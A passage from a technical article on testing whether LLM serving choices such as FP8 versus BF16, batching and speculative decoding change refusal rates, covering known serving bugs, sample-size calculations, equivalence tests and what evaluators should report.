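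Abraham and Bucknall reached a similar result with nine developers. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, for example, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but does not specify which dated API version, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", produced them. Anthropic came closest to identifying the served model, stating that it evaluated the final released version of Claude Opus 4.7. But outsiders cannot confirm that the API serves the same weights with the same system prompt and filters.

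The ICML audit also included four small experiments on live systems. One examined responses that steer a user away from harm without refusing. A scorer that recognizes only explicit refusals could count these responses as compliance, so a provider that adopted this style would appear to become less safe. Another found that behaviour varied between endpoints (separate addresses for reaching a model) that all served DeepSeek V3. A third found differences between languages within a single deployment. The fourth repeated prompts over 30 days under deterministic settings and found changes over time.

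### Causes that outside observation cannot separate

The comparison of DeepSeek V3 endpoints lacks the matched arms needed to test serving configurations. One host may store the weights in FP8 and another in BF16, and they may also use different engines, chat templates, batch sizes and filters. Any of these could cause a difference in refusals. According to the audit, its results "cannot be cleanly attributed to a particular mechanism".

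DeepSeek V3 has public weights, so an evaluator could run it locally in FP8 and in BF16 and see which version an endpoint resembles. This comparison is impossible for a closed model. Even for DeepSeek V3, a match would be weak evidence about the format, since a different template might change the refusal rate by the same amount.

If a request is repeated over 30 days and the response changes on day 12, the provider may have updated the model, or the request may have shared a batch with different traffic. Repeating the request several times each day would show whether the change exceeds the usual variation, but not whether new weights, a new number format or a new filter caused it.

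Filters are sometimes easier to identify. When one of Claude Fable 5.2's safety classifiers declines a request, the API marks the response as a refusal and gives a category, so an evaluator can count these separately from refusals the model wrote. Azure applies content filtering to OpenAI's models by default, but OpenAI's own API does not. An evaluator who compared refusals on the two services would be measuring the filter's effect as well as any other differences between the services.

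### A format mismatch in production

Providers can investigate causes that outsiders cannot, but even they may need weeks. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (17 September 2025) describes three overlapping faults that degraded some of Claude's responses in August and early September. A routing error sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs, affecting 0.8% of that model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. A misconfiguration on Google's TPU chips occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in an English answer. The third fault began with a mismatch of number formats and affected the selection of the most probable tokens on TPUs.

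In December 2024, Anthropic found that its TPU software occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. The models computed token probabilities in BF16, but part of the chip works natively in FP32. The compiler, which translates programs into instructions for the chip, converted some operations to FP32 to save time. Operations that should have agreed on the most probable token then sometimes disagreed, and the software dropped the token.

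A simplified sampler shows how this can happen. Suppose one step finds the highest probability in BF16, and the next step, working in FP32, discards every token with a lower probability. The leading token has a probability of 0.702 and the runner-up has 0.2. BF16 rounds 0.702 up to 0.7031, so the second step discards the leading token. It also discards the runner-up, and the output then depends on how the software handles an empty list. A tiny change in probability can prevent the fault. If the leading token's probability were 0.701, BF16 would round it down to 0.6992 and the second step would keep the token.

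Ordinary rounding noise changes the order of plausible tokens only when they are nearly tied. In this example, the top token is lost even though its logit is about 1.26 higher than the next, a gap more than 30 times the typical rounding shift in TinyLlama. The fault removes the token with the highest logit, so its effects have a consistent direction and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. The two steps would have agreed if both had used BF16, so low precision was not the cause.

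If a model begins a refusal with "I" at 95% probability, rounding is unlikely to change that word, but a fault that drops the most probable token could remove it as easily as a word chosen by a narrow margin. Anthropic does not report any effect on refusals, so this is only a possibility.

In late August 2025, Anthropic deployed new sampling code that corrected the format mismatch behind the dropped tokens of 2024, and removed its earlier workaround as no longer necessary. The workaround had also been hiding a separate compiler bug in a fast, approximate routine for finding the most probable tokens. With certain batch sizes and model configurations, that routine sometimes returned completely wrong results, which caused the degraded output of 2025. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it affected some requests to two other models. Anthropic switched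 to an exact routine and moved some further operations to FP32.

The compiler bug did not affect Claude on other companies' platforms, so a test of Haiku 3.5 through Amazon's cloud would not have detected it. Anthropic's own evaluations also failed to detect the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Whether the bug appeared depended on unrelated details, such as which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, which an outside evaluator could easily have mistaken for the ordinary variation between identical runs.

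## How to test and report robustness to seed and number format

An operator who runs a model on their own servers can set the number format, restart the engine and read its logs. This lets them separate causes that API users cannot. The procedure below relies on that control and uses the earlier example of an operator who wants to know whether speculative decoding changes refusals.

### Matching the arms

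The operator should first write down the margin, which is the largest change in refusal rate they would accept, along with the prompts, the scorer and the number of runs. If they choose the margin after seeing the results, they can make it wide enough for the results to pass. Rane registered the hypotheses and pass-or-fail rules before the main runs, and so had to report that one prediction failed because the rule rejected an unchanged server.

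Both arms should use the same number format. The operator should set it explicitly instead of leaving vLLM's option on "auto", and record the format the engine used. The engine version, GPU type, chat template and output limit should also match.

Even careful work can compare number formats under mismatched settings. Beyer and colleagues report that an 8-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an attack success rate 14 points lower than a BF16 version. The 8-bit model scored 71% with Meta's chat template, while the BF16 model scored 85% with a different template. With Meta's template, the BF16 model scored 77%, so the difference is 6 points when both models use the same template.

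If the service will run in more than one format, both arms should run in each of them. With BF16 and FP8 this makes four arms, and the quantity to test is

[R(speculative, FP8) − R(target only, FP8)] − [R(speculative, BF16) − R(target only, BF16)]

where R is the refusal rate. It is tempting to skip the subtraction and compare verdicts instead. Suppose refusals fall by 2.4 points in FP8 and by 1.0 point in BF16, each with a standard error of 1 point. Only the FP8 result is statistically significant. But the two effects differ by 1.4 points, with a standard error of 1.4, so there is no good evidence that the format matters.

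The two target-only arms also show how FP8 alone affects refusals, which may be the larger effect. Kadadekar advises operators to check quantization first, then batching, then the contents of the batch.

### What to repeat

Repeating a run is informative only if the runs differ in something that could change the text. At temperature zero, changing the seed cannot change the text, so the operator should instead restart the server and send the requests in a different order, at least three times for the target-only arm, or switch to batch-invariant kernels.

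At temperatures above zero, the seed should vary from prompt to prompt, and both arms can use the same list of seeds. Shared seeds cancel much of the sampling noise when the feature being tested leaves the sequence of random draws unchanged, as reusing cached work does, because both arms then pick the same token wherever their probabilities agree. Shared seeds help little with speculative decoding, which uses extra draws, so the operator has to average over many responses.

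Larsen recommends one response per prompt at temperature zero, three at low temperature and more above that. These numbers are based on how many seeds are needed to match the majority label of all five seeds more than 97% of the time. Three seeds matched it 97.4% of the time at temperature 0.3, but only 96.0% at 0.7 and 94.8% at 1.0, so five were needed at those two temperatures. But the five-seed label always matches itself, so the data cannot show that five seeds are enough. Each prompt's majority label is also less useful to an operator comparing two configurations than the change in the average.

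### Prompts, controls and labels

Every arm should receive the same prompts, so that differences in prompt difficulty cancel. For any claim about other prompts, the sample size is the number of distinct prompts, even if each one runs many times. A bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, should therefore draw whole prompts and keep all the runs of each prompt together.

Harmful prompts alone cannot show whether a change is specific to refusals, so Kadadekar pairs them with capability questions. If speculative decoding flips 2% of refusals and 2% of grades on the capability questions, the likely cause is general instability in the generated text. The capability answers should be about as long as the responses to the harmful prompts, since longer answers have more chances to diverge. The operator should also decide in advance which prompt sets count as safety tests, because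 moving TruthfulQA between the safety and capability groups removed most of the apparent safety effect in Kadadekar's smaller batching rerun.

Adding a set of harmless requests that sound harmful is worthwhile, because without one, a configuration that refuses more of everything looks safer. Beyer and colleagues argue that every safety result should come with an over-refusal rate, the share of such requests the model refuses. Measuring it takes little compute, because each prompt needs only one response and no attack. They suggest extending XSTest, a small set of such requests, or using the larger CoCoNot, which has 1,306 similar prompts.

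Borderline prompts cause most of the flips, so the operator may also want a set of them. For each item, Rane measured the smallest gap between the two leading tokens at any point in the reference answer. The 10% of items with the smallest gaps accounted for 70% of the flips caused by exact features. A set chosen this way can reveal a fault with few prompts, but its flip rate does not estimate the rate in ordinary traffic, so the operator should report it separately.

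Someone should then read every pair of responses whose label flipped, since most of the apparent flips that Kadadekar reviewed were scoring errors. Two readers, blind to which arm produced each response, would be better than the single reader in Kadadekar's review. They can be shown only the prompt and the response, as the judge model was in another of Kadadekar's studies.

The readers also need a random sample of pairs whose text changed but whose label did not, in case the scorer missed a real change. Beyer and colleagues suggest hand-checking about 100 responses for any new attack or defence, and using more than one judge.

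Running the scorer twice on the same text measures the scorer's noise. The operator should do this for each model, since Larsen's judge was much less consistent on Qwen 2.5's responses than on Llama 3.1's. *LLM judges on trial*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a statistical framework for assessing a judge's reliability and answering the evaluator's main question in the same analysis.

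### How many prompts

The equivalence test passes if the 90% interval for the net change fits inside the margin. With a margin of 3 points, the observed change must therefore be smaller than 3 − 1.645 × SE, where SE is its standard error in points. If the true change is zero, the observed change stays within 1.282 standard errors of zero 80% of the time. The test then has an 80% chance of passing when

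3 = (1.645 + 1.282) × SE

so the standard error has to be about 1.02 points.

Let F be the share of prompts whose labels differ between the arms. If flips are equally likely in both directions, the standard error of the net change over n prompts is √(F/n), as a proportion. The required number of prompts is then

n = F × (1.645 + 1.282)² / 0.03² ≈ 9,515 × F

If 5% of pairs disagree, the test needs about 476 prompts. If the arms use different prompts and the refusal rate is 80%, the variance per prompt rises from 0.05 to 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. Each arm then needs about 3,045 prompts.

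The table applies the same reasoning to other designs. Unless otherwise noted, the margin is 3 points, the true change is zero and the test has an 80% chance of passing.

| Design | Prompts per arm |
|---|---|
| Paired, 2% of pairs disagree | 191 |
| Paired, 5% disagree | 476 |
| Paired, 10% disagree | 952 |
| Paired, 20% disagree | 1,904 |
| Paired, 5% disagree, true change of 1 point | about 770 |
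| Paired, 5% disagree, margin of 1 point | 4,282 |
| Two formats, 5% disagree in each, both must pass | about 600 |
| Difference between the effects in two formats, 5% disagree in each | 952 |
| Different prompts in each arm, 80% refusal rate | 3,045 |

A claim of equivalence in both formats requires both tests to pass. If each test has an 80% chance of passing and their errors are independent, both pass only 64% of the time. The table therefore uses 600, which gives each test a 90% chance. The significance level can stay at 5%, because a false claim would require a test to pass in a format where the true change exceeds the margin.

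F has to come from a pilot run. It includes the flips between identical runs, so an unstable server needs more prompts even if speculative decoding is harmless.

If the model samples its responses, averaging K seeds per prompt divides F by K. Suppose two seeds disagree on 10% of labels. The operator can then use 952 prompts with one response each or 191 prompts with five, and both designs require about 950 responses per arm. More prompts are usually better because they also cover more kinds of request. Extra seeds make sense when good prompts are scarce.

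The formula fails when flips are very rare, because the bell-curve approximation behind the test is inaccurate with so few events. For F = 1%, the formula gives 96 prompts, of which only one would flip on average.

### When no label flips

A test in which no label flips still leaves room for a true flip rate above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no flips on n independent prompts is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on p. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is roughly

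p < 3/n

Kadadekar saw no flips in 55 cases with batch-invariant kernels, so the upper bound on the flip rate is about 5.5%. This bound applies only to cases that had flipped before, as all 55 had. It also assumes that the cases are independent, but some may be the same prompt at different batch sizes. If the 55 cases came from only 20 distinct prompts, the bound would be about 15%.

The same formula gives the earlier upper bound of 0.5% for Kadadekar's 600 hand-inspected texts. But these came from three pairs of models, with 200 texts per pair, so the upper bound for any one pair is 1.5%.

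The same bound applies to the net change, so finding no flips in 100 distinct prompts is just enough to rule out a change of 3 percentage points.

### Bitwise-identical or realistic runs

At temperature zero, the operator can either use batch-invariant kernels, which make every run repeat exactly, or keep the ordinary kernels and send traffic like the real service's.

A test is far more sensitive when runs repeat exactly. Rane's pass-or-fail rule was inconclusive for five of the seven exact features with ordinary kernels, but all seven passed with batch-invariant kernels.

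Testing with batch-invariant kernels also takes less GPU time than repeating runs with ordinary ones. It needs only one run per arm, so an operator with 1,000 prompts generates 2,000 responses. The slowdown was about 4% on Rane's GPU and about 60% in the faster of Thinking Machines' two early versions, so those responses take as much GPU time as about 2,100 to 3,200 ordinary ones. Three runs of each arm with ordinary kernels take 6,000. If the two arms produce identical texts, nobody has to score or read them.

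The test may use different kernels from the service. If so, it would miss the variation that users see and could not catch a bug in an ordinary kernel.

For a feature that ought to be exact, such as speculative decoding, it makes sense to first compare texts generated with the feature on and off, using batch-invariant kernels. Any difference then points to a fault in the feature or to a step that fell back on an ordinary kernel. A smaller set of runs on the real configuration can follow, mainly to catch large faults and measure the noise floor. A change of precision, such as a switch to FP8, will alter the text whichever kernels the operator uses, so runs on the real configuration matter more and need the full number of prompts.

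In both cases, the operator should confirm that the feature was running, as Rane did by reading the engine's counters before and after each task.

An operator could also serve the model with batch-invariant kernels all the time. The test and the service would then use the same arithmetic, and refusals at temperature zero would no longer depend on traffic. This looks worthwhile if the overhead is 4%, but much less so if it is 60%.

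Evaluators of hosted models cannot choose the kernels. The best they can do is alternate requests between the two arms, so that an unannounced update affects both, and repeat each arm often enough to estimate the noise.

### What to report

The table is a model report for the speculative decoding test, with ordinary kernels and two formats. All the values are invented.

| Item | BF16 | FP8 |
|---|---|---|
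| Engine | vLLM 0.33.0, ordinary kernels | same |
| Format of weights, computation and cache | BF16, BF16, BF16 | FP8, FP8, BF16 |
| Hardware | one H100 | same |
| Batching | up to 64 requests at once, new order in each run | same |
| Temperature and seeds | 0; seed has no effect | same |
| Distinct harmful prompts | 1,000 | same 1,000 |
| Refusal rate, target only | 81.4% | 80.2% |
| Refusal rate, speculative | 81.1% | 79.6% |
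| Byte-identity | 64% | 57% |
| Flips from refused to complied | 19 | 27 |
| Flips from complied to refused | 16 | 21 |
| Flip rate | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| Noise floor, from three target-only runs | 3.2% | 4.5% |
| Net change in refusals, with 90% interval | −0.3 points (−1.3 to +0.7) | −0.6 points (−1.7 to +0.5) |
| Margin, set in advance | ±3 points | ±3 points |
| Scorer error: false flips | 13 of 35 | 17 of 48 |
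| Scorer error: missed flips in 100 changed texts | 0 | 0 |
| Capability grades flipped, with noise floor | 3.1% (3.0%) | 3.9% (3.8%) |

The intervals come from the flips. If b prompts go from refused to complied and c go the other way, the standard error of the net change is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

For BF16, the standard error is about 0.59 points, and the interval extends 1.645 times that on either side of the estimate. Readers can check this result if the report gives both flip counts and the number of prompts, but not if it gives only the two refusal rates. The difference between the effects in the two formats is −0.3 points, with an interval of about −1.8 to +1.2 if their errors are independent.

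A properly limited conclusion would read: "For direct harmful requests like these 1,000, with this model, engine and GPU at temperature zero, speculative decoding changed the refusal rate by less than 3 points in both BF16 and FP8." The operator can add that labels flipped about as often as they do between identical runs. The data do not support a claim that no refusal changed, or any claim about sampled responses, other formats or prompts an attacker has searched for.

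Larsen's list of settings is a good model for the technical half of such a table. It includes the GPU, batch size, seeds, output limit, judge temperature, and versions of the engine and supporting software, but not the number format.

### Where other recommendations differ

The sources quoted here disagree about which settings to hold constant, but none disputes that evaluators should use more prompts, state their uncertainty and document their settings.

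Beyer and colleagues want evaluators to judge several sampled responses per prompt instead of relying on greedy decoding. Most chatbots sample, and a model that refuses under greedy decoding may comply in a fraction of sampled responses. Sampling is therefore the right way to estimate the risk of a service that samples. Greedy decoding is better for testing whether a serving feature is exact, because sampling noise would hide a small fault. An operator whose service samples needs both tests.

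Beyer and colleagues also give two arguments against their own advice to use large prompt sets. Large sets take a lot of compute when each prompt needs an automated attack, and GCG takes 256,000 forward passes per prompt at its default settings. If an effect is large, 50 prompts may be enough to show it. Neither argument matters much in a serving comparison, where the effects are small and each prompt needs only one response per run. Their proposal for a small fixed development set alongside the full benchmark is still useful, since the operator needs a pilot run to estimate F.

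Kadadekar advises testing the exact configuration that will serve users. In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) instead varied the configuration. They scored three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on five alignment-related benchmarks, using up to 48 combinations of prompt template, decoding setting, number of worked examples and scoring method. For each pair of models, they calculated the share of combinations that contradicted the more common ranking. This share reached 47.9% on TruthfulQA, close to the maximum possible 50%. On XSTest, all six possible rankings of the three models appeared.

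These reversals are changes in which model scores higher, not flips in the label of a single prompt. Number format contributed little to them. In 54 matched comparisons by Li and colleagues, scores under BF16 and NF4, a 4-bit format, typically differed by 1.7 points. The ranking of the three models was the same in 17 of 18 cases.

One score, Yi-1.5-9B's on XSTest, moved much further. It was 70.5% in the 4-bit format and 49.8% in BF16 when the scorer compared the probabilities of fixed answers. When the scorer read the model's written answers instead, with the same template, the two formats differed by at most 5.4 points. An operator should therefore test robustness to format with the same scoring method it will use to support its safety claim.

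Li and colleagues also propose a disclosure card that lists the settings (including quantization and a code that identifies the weights), the range of scores under other reasonable settings, and what the evaluator did not vary. The range is useful when a developer claims that one model is safer than another, because readers will run both models in many configurations. An operator with one configuration needs it less. The card has no fields for the engine, GPU or batching, and Li and colleagues concede that whoever picks the range of settings can game it.

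Their own experience is also a reason to record the version of the evaluation code. An audit found eight bugs, one of which cut the test question off the end of long prompts. After the fixes, individual scores changed by up to 51 points, more than twice the largest effect of the number format.

Official guidance covers many of the same points for capability tests. *Best Practice* (2026) comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries (including the United States and Britain) and the European Union. It warns that output varies even at temperature zero, partly because of batching. It recommends running several trials per item, calculating how many items are needed, recording the provider and any known serving details, and checking automated judges against human labels. But it does not cover refusal testing or evaluations of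 how likely a model is to behave in a certain way.

The same document warns that quantization or engine bugs can degrade a served model, and suggests comparing the model's scores with published ones. This comparison will catch a badly broken server, but it would have missed the FP8 cache in Rane's experiment, which flipped grades with little change in accuracy.

The US standards agency NIST invited comments until 31 March 2026 on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft of voluntary practices for choosing, running and reporting benchmarks. It also published a statistical report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026). According to the agency's summary, *New Report*, evaluators should state whether they are measuring performance on a fixed set of questions or on the wider population of similar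 questions. Measuring performance on the wider population requires a wider interval, because the interval must also account for the choice of questions.

In a greedy comparison with batch-invariant kernels, each configuration gives the same answers on every run, so the operator can count the flips on the fixed set of prompts, and the net change has no statistical uncertainty. The interval reflects only uncertainty about other prompts. An operator who cares only about a particular list of forbidden requests can skip the equivalence test and read the ones that flipped.

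The statistical report favours mixed models, a type of regression that estimates how hard each question is and separates variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question. The summary gives two tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On one, the models answered each question more consistently, but their scores varied more between questions. Two sets of harmful prompts with the same refusal rate could differ in the same way, and the set with less consistent answers would produce more flips.

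The AI Security Institute recommends a Bayesian version of this approach, available in the free software HiBayES, for evaluations with small samples and several layers of data. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) compares it with simpler methods. Methods that ignored the layers gave biased estimates, which could create false differences between models. A bootstrap that resampled whole groups accounted for the layers, but its estimates shifted more with the amount of data.

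With 1,000 paired prompts and one response per arm, the simple interval above is adequate. A layered model is more useful when the operator has several small prompt sets with repeated runs. It can use all the data to estimate the effect of speculative decoding separately for jailbreak prompts and blatant requests, so averaging is less likely to hide an effect confined to one set.
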